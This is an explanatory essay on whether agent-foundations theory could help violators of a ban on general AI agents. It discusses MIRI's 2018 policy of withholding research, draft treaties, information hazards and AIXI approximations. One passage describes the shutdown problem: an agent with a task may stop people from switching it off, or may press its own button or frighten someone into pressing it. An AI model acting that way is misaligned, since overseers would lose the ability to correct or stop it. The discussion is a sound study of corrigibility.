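# Could theoretical research on AI agents help people break a ban on building them?

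## Agent-foundations theory, bans on general agents, and what a capability hazard is

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and optimize. Most people who do it hope to make AI alignment possible, meaning that AI systems far more capable than humans would reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. They mainly produce definitions, theorems and thought experiments. Because this work needs no AI agents and very little computing power, people who propose to ban the most dangerous AI systems often count on it to continue during the ban until somebody understands enough to build such systems safely.

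Suppose such a ban is in force and inspectors watch the large computing centres. A mathematician proves a theorem about how a planning system could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and posts it online in the hope that it will someday help make a safe machine. A group that is secretly building a prohibited agent reads the theorem and sees why its planner keeps failing. The mathematician has broken no rule, but her theorem has brought the group closer to success. Would a ban have to control what theorists publish as well as what engineers build?

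### The problems of agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, wrote much of the field's early literature. Five of its problems are fairly representative of what the theorists work on.

Textbook models of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller, he can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Existing theory describes agents like Alexei well. In AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter, the agent considers every program q that could be producing its observations, weights each one by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. No computer can run AIXI,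 but it is clear what the model describes. The paper's second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can improve or damage herself. She has no controller, and her choice is itself a fact about the world. Every real robot, program and person is in Emmy's position, and embedded agency is the problem of working out what good reasoning is for such agents.

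In decision theory, choosing the best action requires working out what would happen if the agent took each available one. Emmy can have trouble doing this even when the choice is easy. Suppose she can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and she cares only about money. If she knows her own workings well enough to be certain she won't take the $5, then taking it has probability zero, and the standard formula for what would follow, P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A), gives 0/0, which is undefined.

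Agents that rely on proofs can get stuck, but they can also make a worse mistake, such as taking $5 when they could take $10. Suppose an agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Now let Q be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If Q had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of Q would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of Q would therefore make Q true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if Q is provable, then Q" can prove Q. This is written □(□Q → Q) → □Q, where □ means "it is provable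 that". So the agent, given enough time to search, finds a proof of Q and takes the $5, and more search time does not fix the mistake.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates logical uncertainty with a box that has one entrance and two exits. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine carries a ball to one of the exits. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box can assign probabilities to the exits in the ordinary way. But even a person with the full blueprint may not know where the ball will come out, because tracing the blueprint takes too long. Ordinary probability theory does not cover this second case, because it assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of what they believe. A theory of logical uncertainty would specify how confident people should be about things they could work out by thought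 alone but have not. Garrabrant and colleagues made an early attempt at such a theory in 2016 with logical induction. They weakened the requirement that no possible series of bets could exploit the reasoner, so that it applied only to bets that someone could compute quickly.

Agent-foundations researchers also study how an AI system could trust a more intelligent successor, a problem they call Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Engineers can verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but it is harder to verify an AI general that must run a whole war. A system that designs a more intelligent replacement faces the same difficulty. It cannot work out in advance what the replacement would do in every situation, because if it could, the replacement would not be more intelligent. It therefore needs general grounds for trusting the replacement. The natural argument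 is "my successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound". Soares and Fallenstein point out that, by results from Gödel and others, a formal system that reasons this way about itself is inconsistent.

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it. An agent with a task to finish has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. If its designers reward it for being off, it has a reason to press its shutdown button itself, or to frighten someone into pressing it. The shutdown problem is to find preferences under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button but does nothing to cause or prevent the press. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein reported only work on toy versions of the problem.

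Some of these problems matter more than others to someone building a capable system. A builder who only wants capability can ignore the shutdown button, but a good account of how to reason with too little time, or of how a system can improve itself without breaking, might be useful in almost any capable system. Soares and Fallenstein tried to choose problems whose solutions would help with aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general. They thought existing methods of counterfactual reasoning, though flawed, were already strong enough to support smarter-than-human systems. If they were right, a builder can do without the better theory. But their own model of what theory should achieve is Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. That description gave programmers the basic tools of computer chess, which suggests that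 theory meant to improve understanding can also help people build.

Progress has also been uneven across the problems. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rates the institute's own results for 2015, 2016 and 2017 on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Logical uncertainty and the problem of learning about a world that contains you, rated together, received 5, 5 and 2. Error tolerance, which includes corrigibility, received 1, 1 and 2. One organization's ratings of itself over three years are weak evidence, but they suggest that the work closest to general reasoning advanced faster than the work that only a safety-minded designer would want.

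### Deconfusion

MIRI calls the aim of this work deconfusion. In a research update, MIRI (2018) defines it as enabling people to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Nate Soares, who led the institute at the time, gives infinity as an example. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. By twenty, Soares no longer was. He was not as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor, who helped work out the modern concepts, but he had been able to learn them from others.

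This ease of transfer creates the difficulty for a ban. If a student can pick up a concept from a paper, so can a violator (a state, organization or person who tries to build a prohibited system).

Almost nobody would use the theoretical results directly as programs. Demski and Garrabrant compare their position to that of a computer scientist whose abstract model a programmer dismisses as too slow to use. The computer scientist replies that nobody should run the model, but that it helps explain something that also matters in the programs people do want to run. Soares similarly said in 2018 that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction or MIRI's decision theories, and that MIRI did not intend them to. Someone trying to break a ban probably won't find a method for building an agent in this literature, but might find a clear concept that makes such a method easier to invent.

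### What a ban would forbid

No such ban exists yet, but there are several drafts. The most detailed is MIRI's own, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty targets artificial superintelligence (ASI), which here means AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive work. The figures below come from MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

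| What someone wants to do | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Train a model with more than 10²² operations | Report it, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Train an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Move it to a monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI work. Sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and make up a cluster about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's. GPT-4 was the first model estimated to have passed 10²⁵ operations in training, ten times the level at which the draft treaty would prohibit training altogether.

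National bills are blunter. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version sets the threshold for "advanced" at 10²⁵ operations, and both versions are in committee. A British bill would ban superintelligence and curb its precursors, but it is a private member's bill, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law.

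None of these texts targets agents as such. A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals across many domains by planning and acting, unlike a tool built for one task. Some writers would regulate agency directly. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues for measuring and controlling how much agency a system has, and criticizes existing benchmarks for conflating agency with intelligence. "Agent ban" here covers bans on general agents and bans on the more capable systems they could lead to. Regulators enforcing a ban on general agents would need a sound definition of an agent, which agent foundations researchers are trying to produce, so the regulators might use the theory themselves.

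Such bans would leave theory running for two reasons. First, MIRI concedes that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so it builds its treaty around chips, which come from a handful of factories. Proofs need no chips, so the chip rules would not stop theorists from working or sharing their results. Second, MIRI describes the treaty as a way to gain time, in part for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, and a ban on all alignment theory would waste much of that time.

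The draft treaty restricts research on algorithms and hardware that pushes general capabilities toward superintelligence or undermines verification. It is not obvious how that rule would apply to a theorem about agents. Alignment research also sometimes goes beyond theory. By 2018 MIRI had begun writing software to test its ideas, and one of its aims was a new foundation for optimization that could replace gradient descent, the method engineers use to train today's neural networks. Its staff wanted a method that was easier to understand and align, not a faster one, but a working replacement would still interest anyone who builds AI.

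### What counts as a capability hazard

The vocabulary for harmful knowledge comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguishes several ways information travels, three of which matter here.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The closest equivalents in AI would be a trained model's parameters or working training code, and agent-foundations research produces very little of either.

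An idea hazard is a risk that comes from spreading a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's examples are the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb and the idea of growing bacteria along an antibiotic gradient to breed resistance. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea to work out the rest. Even knowing that something is possible can help, because it tells others that the effort is worthwhile. If publishing alignment theory is dangerous, the danger is mostly an idea hazard.

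An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea helps an adversary, even though the idea may already be public. The adversary has a huge number of avenues to explore and does not know which to try, so singling one out saves a long search. Trying to suppress theory can create the same hazard. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A public list of forbidden topics in decision theory would show adversaries which topics to study.

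A capability hazard is a type of information hazard. It is the risk that a research result, once known, helps someone build a more capable or a prohibited AI system, whether the result was published or leaked. Without a ban, the most likely beneficiary is an ordinary AI company, but under a ban the main concern is someone violating it. Bostrom's "artificial intelligence hazard", which the Alignment Forum's page *Information Hazards* reproduces, is a separate category. It covers danger that comes from how clever a program is, whereas a capability hazard comes from knowledge that helps people make such a program.

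Two other dangers of alignment theory are easy to mistake for this one, and they call for different remedies.

Alignment theory could cause a catastrophe if it is wrong. For example, someone might publish a solution to the shutdown problem with a subtle gap in the proof, a government might later lift its ban partly because of it, and the resulting system might resist shutdown. This would not be a capability hazard, since nobody would have learned how to build anything more capable. Bostrom explicitly leaves harm from false information out of his account. Secrecy would tend to make this danger worse, because fewer people would check the proof.

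Someone might also use a correct theory to do harm with a lawful tool. Soares and Fallenstein describe work on programs that can read each other's source code and so cooperate reliably in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best jointly by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Rival firms might use the same idea to make their pricing software collude. Customers would lose money, but no one would have built a system that the agent ban prohibits, so the natural response would be to enforce competition law against the firms.

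### Counterfactual uplift, and three claims that people run together

A result could be useful to a violator even if publishing it would add little, because the violator might already have it or soon get it elsewhere. A review of writing on information hazards by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, separates the potency of information, which is the size of the effect it could have, from its "counterfactual rarity", which depends on how many others already have it or soon will. If potency is high and rarity is low, it makes sense to control what people do with the information, as states do when they outlaw building nuclear weapons, whose general design is widely known. Nonlinear suggests considering control of the information itself only when both are high. By this reasoning, limiting the publication of theory about AI agents needs a stronger justification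 than banning their construction, because it restricts knowledge rather than conduct.

Counterfactual uplift is the help a violator gets from a published result beyond what they would have had without its publication. In terms of probability:

uplift = P(violator succeeds | result published) − P(violator succeeds | result not published)

Even if a result is not published, the violator may discover it independently, steal it, or reach the same end by another method, and the second term includes all of these possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prohibited system would need 100 units of computation with ordinary methods and that a new theorem would cut this to 50. Suppose also that an older trick, already public, would cut it to 60 but can't be combined with the theorem. Publishing the theorem would then save 50 units for a violator who has nothing else, but only 10 for one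 who knows the older trick. If the violator's own mathematicians would have proved the theorem a year later anyway, publication only brings that 10-unit saving forward by a year.

People can also underestimate how dangerous an idea is. Nonlinear warns against assuming that something is widely known because you know it, and quotes an argument that unsophisticated bad actors may miss simple inferences but readily learn them from others. It also quotes a suggestion that the key insight may sometimes be much harder to reach than all the steps after it. In such cases most of the danger comes from a general idea, of the kind that deconfusion research aims to produce.

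People who argue about whether alignment theory is safe to publish tend to run together three claims:

1. The result helps builders of AI systems at all.
2. Its publication helps violators more than they would otherwise have been helped.
3. Its publication helps violators more than it helps safety.

Whether a result helps builders at all depends partly on what kind of theory alignment turns out to need, and MIRI has offered analogies for two possibilities. The first is interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number. It took careful thought to develop and guarantees that errors stay within known limits, but it does not make any computation faster. If alignment theory is like that, builders gain no capability from it and theorists should publish as widely as they can. The second is probability theory. Knowing it is not enough to build an image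 classifier, and a programmer can build one without thinking much about it, but the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. MIRI found both possibilities plausible in 2018, and that uncertainty is part of why it decided that year to withhold most of its results by default.

Even if the theory does resemble probability theory, publishing it may not give violators any uplift, since they may already have the idea or be about to have it. A result can also give violators uplift while doing far more for safety. Nonlinear's review includes a formula for this comparison, which defines the value of a public statement about a catastrophic risk as the increase in the chance of survival through better preparation, minus the increase in the risk because bad actors now know. Both terms are changes in probability, so they share a unit, but estimates of either for a theorem in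 decision theory are unlikely to be precise.

During a ban, a violator can use a theorem as soon as it is published, while a law-abiding engineer who would use it to build a safe superintelligence has to wait until the ban ends, perhaps decades later. The engineer could in principle learn of it then, so the case for publishing sooner rests largely on its use to other theorists. Soares expected deconfusion to be serial work, in which people have to resolve some confusions before they can resolve others. If so, withholding a result for ten years may delay all the work that depends on it.

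## MIRI's 2018 policy of withholding research by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This policy, nondisclosure by default, is a voluntary form of publication control, which covers any rule that delays, limits or forbids the release of research. AI researchers normally post their papers online first. Axios (2018), in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, described MIRI as the first organization to stop publishing all its findings openly, and called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research.

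MIRI faced the question of whether alignment theorists can tell which of their results are safe to publish. It was thinking about ordinary AI developers, not about anyone breaking a ban, but a ban would raise the same question.

### The five reasons

MIRI gave five reasons for the policy, and three of them have nothing to do with helping the wrong people. The institute was in a hurry to reduce existential risk. Its researchers expected to reach the important ideas faster if they did not have to write everything up or defend their intuitions to a wide audience. They also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else. Soares thought MIRI's work was at best at the stage of Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism over hundreds of pages. James Clerk Maxwell later compressed those intuitions into a few equations, and most physicists could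 skip the notebooks and wait for the equations.

The other two reasons do concern capability hazards. MIRI thought it "not unreasonable to be anxious" that deconfusion might lead to insights about capabilities, and had found that researchers thought more freely when they could set that worry aside. Even when a fear turned out to be silly, it helped that researchers could talk to a colleague first and examine the fear only before telling the world.

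So an institute that didn't fear capability hazards could have adopted much the same rule. Soares pointed out that many startup founders work in secret because it helps them focus. The policy is therefore limited evidence of how dangerous MIRI believed its theory to be. Soares also said that he was only describing how he saw the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position.

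### Interval arithmetic or probability theory

The argument about capability hazards relies on MIRI's two analogies for a finished theory of alignment, interval arithmetic and probability theory. For the square root of a number between 2 and 3, interval arithmetic gives bounds of about 1.41 and 1.74, but it doesn't make matrix multiplication any faster. If alignment theory turned out like this, MIRI wanted the people building capable systems to adopt it.

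Alignment theory might instead resemble probability theory, which does not itself classify images but shaped machine learning. In that case, MIRI thought it "much less clear" that releasing the research widely would do good, though it did not claim that release would do net harm.

MIRI could not tell which kind of theory it would end up with, because deconfusion produces concepts whose uses depend on other ideas that people may have five or ten years later. Since alignment and capabilities are closely related, MIRI treated ideas in the area as potentially relevant to capabilities until somebody showed that they were harmless. It concluded that it should delay releases, potentially for a very long time.

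Deep scientific ideas often find uses nobody expected, and waiting may not reveal what those uses are. If they only become clear once many people try to apply an idea, a small group that keeps it private may learn little in ten years, and may never be able to call it harmless. The benefit of withholding also shrinks over that time. MIRI conceded that the later it released something, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely it was that somebody would discover it independently.

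MIRI also thought that its current ideas had little practical use, but it expected them to become useful once somebody had distilled them, and they might then help people build capable AI. A distilled theory would help someone breaking a ban as well as a careful engineer, just as Maxwell's equations would be more useful to both than Faraday's notebooks. On this view, withholding early work does little harm but also gives little protection, and the hard decision is whether to release the finished theory. MIRI left that decision for later and kept the option of sharing a result only with selected groups, such as other closed safety teams.

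The worry also depended on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) would arrive. If deep learning was already close to producing AGI, new concepts were less likely to influence capabilities research in time, and MIRI's work would matter mostly where it applied directly to deep-learning systems. The hazard is greater when people have many years to turn concepts into methods, which a ban is meant to provide. MIRI's staff disagreed in 2018 about when AGI would arrive, and Soares was unwilling to commit to a policy that was safe only if it was near.

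### Thinking in closed rooms

MIRI claimed that secrecy would speed up its research. Its researchers knew that their work could unpredictably lead to ideas for making AI more capable. According to MIRI, many of them therefore shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they rarely had, because it took so much effort. Soares noticed himself doing this, and he feared that the ideas they avoided included most of the deep ones they were looking for.

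MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms. Everyone there knew that nothing discussed would be shared outside except, perhaps, after a long and irritating bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported thinking more freely and taking their brainstorming further.

The evidence for this is thin. People were describing their own thinking and knew which rooms were closed, and MIRI gave no comparison with similar open meetings. The retreats may have helped because they were retreats, rather than because they were closed. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) says that small gatherings of alignment researchers seem to lead to unusually many productive conversations, and attributes much of this to their novelty and short duration.

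The inhibition itself is more plausible, since people in another field recognized it. Bensinger (2018) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions*, and David Manheim replied that biosecurity has a parallel problem. People there avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats, because the discussion could prompt bad actors to look into them. He wrote that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss "imposes a real cost". A closed research group removes this problem only for its members. A theorist working alone at a university would still have to choose between publishing an idea and keeping it to herself.

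### Secrecy between colleagues

The closed-room argument assumes that colleagues inside the room can talk freely, but Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls otherwise in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI.) She recalls that many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. Management told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they were on a secret project. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. People at MIRI also discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when AI would arrive, because they thought a real conversation about the subject would bring AI sooner. She later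 published similar forecasting work.

Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy, so her account may not describe how the policy worked afterwards. Readers disagreed about whether the earlier practice made sense. One thought it perverse to stop alignment researchers from talking to each other, since they most needed to be productive. Others pointed out that armies and intelligence agencies tell people only what they need to know for their work. Some secrets will get out anyway, and limiting what each person knows limits the damage. It may also be too late to set up rules once a group knows it has a dangerous secret.

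Both sides have a point, but dividing research into compartments removes much of the benefit of doing it in private. Researchers in a closed group benefit from being able to say anything to everyone in it, and compartments limit what each of them hears. An institute that worries about leaks from its own staff will therefore lose some of the speed it hoped to gain from secrecy.

Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017, and she believes MIRI's secrecy contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that she had left out important context. He blamed a different circle of people who overlapped socially with MIRI, though he admitted he did not have hard evidence for all his points. Soares accepted that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but thought she had misconstrued some of their conversations. In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor disputed Alexander's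 explanation and also argued that MIRI's security practices hid the information people needed to judge whether the practices were necessary. That argument does not depend on what caused her illness, which outsiders can't settle.

### The expected costs

MIRI expected the policy to have several drawbacks. Attracting and assessing new researchers would be harder, because fewer people could try working with its staff. Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its ideas, and could give it less feedback in return. Donors would struggle to judge whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also take effort and cause social difficulties. MIRI planned to work hard on the hiring problem, was not very worried about slowing others down, and expected to bear the remaining drawbacks in full. It still predicted that the policy would significantly speed up progress overall.

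MIRI continued to attract funding under the policy. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and about $2 million from other donors, and it skipped its winter fundraiser. Hiring was slower than planned. In a review of 2018, MIRI reported that it had added three research staff toward a target of ten by the end of 2019, and thought it would most likely reach six to eight. But the policy had been public for only a few weeks when 2018 ended, so it probably explains little of that shortfall.

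Outsiders thought the policy could also hurt people outside MIRI. A commenter on Bensinger's post who planned a dissertation on limiting what agents do said it would be frustrating to end up duplicating ideas MIRI already had. Donald Hobson said that a young person who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its existing work, so he suggested posting even rough notes once the staff were confident the notes were safe. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building up the field but sensible for an institute that cared only about its own research progress.

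John Maxwell argued that duplication can be useful. He cited an account of NASA having three teams independently write the same software and letting the programs vote, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Separate safety teams might likewise miss different flaws, but duplication only helps if they eventually compare results.

### What MIRI withheld and what it published

MIRI withheld the technical details of research directions it had begun in 2017. One was the search for a replacement for gradient descent that was intended to apply just as broadly. Its staff were also trying to work out parts of cognition that a person could follow as reasoning, without returning to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. They also ran experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that anyone had put into a computational environment before. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming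 language with strong links to mathematical logic. Soares said that the work would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and guessed that most outsiders would consider it academic.

That same autumn MIRI published "Embedded Agency", which laid out the main problems of agent foundations. It also kept publishing theorems. Its list of 2018 results includes Sam Eisenstat's solution to one version of the tiling problem, which asks how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. MIRI released this solution, although it is the sort of result that might worry people enforcing an agent ban.

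MIRI may have withheld more than the software, and it may not have considered agent foundations safe. A larger share of its research stayed private in 2018 than Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent-foundations work, had expected. Two years later MIRI said that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default, and that its published work was unrepresentative of the whole.

Keeping some research private also made MIRI harder to assess. Garrabrant had predicted its 2018 progress on the five-point scale MIRI had used for earlier years. He then graded the published work against his predictions.

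| Area | Predicted | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| World-models for an agent that is part of its world | 3 | 1 |
| Trusting and correcting more capable successors | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts from working at cross purposes | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI warned that these grades were not a good guide to its overall progress, since they left out all private work. It made no predictions for the following year because it could not say what it would disclose. Outsiders lost one of the few ways to check MIRI's progress against its own forecasts.

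MIRI checked results for danger before it had a general policy. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was safe to release. She found this striking because the work contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which she called an even more extreme case. Salamon does not say what the checks involved, so it is hard to know how much they could have caught. In both cases, MIRI examined a particular result and then released it. Under the 2018 policy, a result that seemed harmless would usually stay inside MIRI unless somebody expected its release to do some specific good.

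### How the withheld work turned out

In December 2019 MIRI described progress on the new directions as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's strategy update, Soares wrote that the search for new foundations had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The work was also moving too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported less concrete progress than expected. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research or turned to something else.

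The project's failure is some evidence against the prediction that secrecy would speed up the research, but does not refute it. Nobody ran the same project in the open, and Soares did not name secrecy as a possible cause of the failure.

The failure also doesn't show that the withheld work was harmless. A method of optimization could fall short of what alignment needs and still help somebody build a capable system. None of the accounts above, friendly or hostile, reports that a withheld result leaked or that anyone outside used one. The policy may have worked, MIRI may have had nothing worth stealing, or a result may have leaked and nobody outside could recognize it. Only people who had seen the withheld work could say which is most likely.

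An organization can give outsiders some evidence of its secrets' value without revealing them. It could demonstrate what a secret makes possible, let an independent expert examine it in confidence, or publish other work of similar quality. MIRI came closest to the last, with "Embedded Agency" and two theoretical frameworks it published in 2020. Cartesian frames tre
 the boundary between an agent and its environment as depending on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world. Both frameworks suggest that MIRI's researchers could do original work, but they reveal little about the secret projects, which had different aims and used software much more.

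Keeping a failure secret can also waste other researchers' time. A theorist outside MIRI who wants an alternative to gradient descent can learn from the 2020 update that one attempt failed, but not what the researchers tried or where they got stuck, so she may spend years on the same failed approach.

A smaller MIRI team ran into the publication problem again. Kwa (2023), in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, describes a group that Soares loosely mentored between September 2022 and September 2023. Its members worried that they were unlikely to achieve anything large, while sharing their ideas might carry a fixed chance, say 15%, of a big advance in capabilities whether or not they succeeded. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of succeeding and H the harm from the advance. If the team shares its ideas, the project is worth doing only when

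p × V > 0.15 × H

If p is 10%, success has to be worth more than 1.5 times the harm, and if p is 1%, more than 15 times. Team members said it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters, so the calculation was of little use. They still wanted the project to become less private over time, because they could not get feedback on specific ideas without describing them.

### From research to policy

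By then MIRI was changing its strategy. Bourgon (2024) explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. From 2023 it pursued an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and tried to explain the danger to a broad audience. It continued to do research but expected to give it lower priority than these two efforts. The draft treaty of 2025 belongs to this later phase.

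In 2024 MIRI also parted with its agent-foundations team. Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but chose full separation. This puzzled some readers, since the point of a pause is to use the time, possibly for research like this. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member personally thought the field did more good than harm.

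Some supporters of the team welcomed the split because an independent group could set its own agenda and raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. But no lasting institution took MIRI's place. A new network applied for funding on behalf of several former members but won only a little, and most researchers continued to apply for grants individually. MIRI could withhold a result for years while its staff privately discussed whether to release it. A theorist who lives on individual grants has no such colleagues to consult and usually needs published work to win the next grant.

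## How a theory of agency could help someone build an agent

A theorist who has to decide alone whether to publish a result needs some idea of how it could end up in a working agent. She might define an ideal agent that no computer can run, and a programmer might then write a program that approximates it. Her theory might give builders a reason to try one kind of design rather than another. She might remove a fault that had made agents useless or too risky to use. Or she might draw attention to an approach that builders knew about but had neglected. There are real examples of each, although theory contributed very little to some of them.

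### AIXI and the programs that imitate it

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the clearest example of an ideal agent that somebody later turned into a program. The agent acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. If it looks m steps ahead, its choice at time t is

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ_{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program q that would output exactly what the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular future. It adds up the programs' weights, 2^(−ℓ(q)), which are larger for shorter programs. The agent multiplies this sum by the total reward in that future. It then works backwards from the last step to the present, averaging over what the world might do and picking the best action at each step.

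An agent that reasons this way learns quickly. If the shortest computer program that could generate its world is K bits long, the expected squared errors in the agent's predictions add up to at most K × ln 2, however long it runs. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 693.

Nobody knew whether such a theory could lead to a practical algorithm until *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced the theory's two impossible parts. It replaced the set of all programs with context tree weighting, a method from 1995 that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones and averages over many simple prediction rules. It also replaced the search through all futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and samples promising actions more often. Tic-tac-toe has nine actions and 19,683 possible observations, so an exhaustive search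 nine steps ahead would cover more than 10⁴⁷ futures, but the program managed with 2,500 samples per move.

The program started without knowing the rules of any game. On a single workstation it came close to the best possible play on several small tasks:

| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Guessing which of two doors hides a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
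| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

Veness and his colleagues also tested the program on a version of Pacman in which the player sees only nearby walls and a few hints about food and ghosts. The program learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound, because it can only learn worlds that are predictable from a short stretch of recent history.

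The theory gave the programmers a reason to combine a particular kind of predictor and planner, and the result did at least as well as two rival learning programs on every task where the programmers compared them. But other people had invented both parts for other purposes. Hutter had published his theory by 2001, and the tree-search method that Veness and colleagues adapted dates from 2006, so someone reviewing AIXI for danger in 2001 could not have named the algorithm that would make it runnable.

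Other researchers have continued this work, but still on fairly small problems. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) quotes Hutter's hope that AIXI could be a "gold standard" for research on general AI, and attempts a different approximation of it. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the program of Veness and colleagues so that programmers can more easily give it background knowledge.

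### Logical induction

Logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics, is much harder to turn into a useful program. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a conjecture a 50% chance today, anyone may buy or sell shares in it for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems.

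A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader that a computer can run quickly (in polynomial time) exploits its prices. One consequence is that its prices must eventually settle down. If the price of a conjecture kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. Similar arguments show that the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7, long before anyone could calculate the digit.

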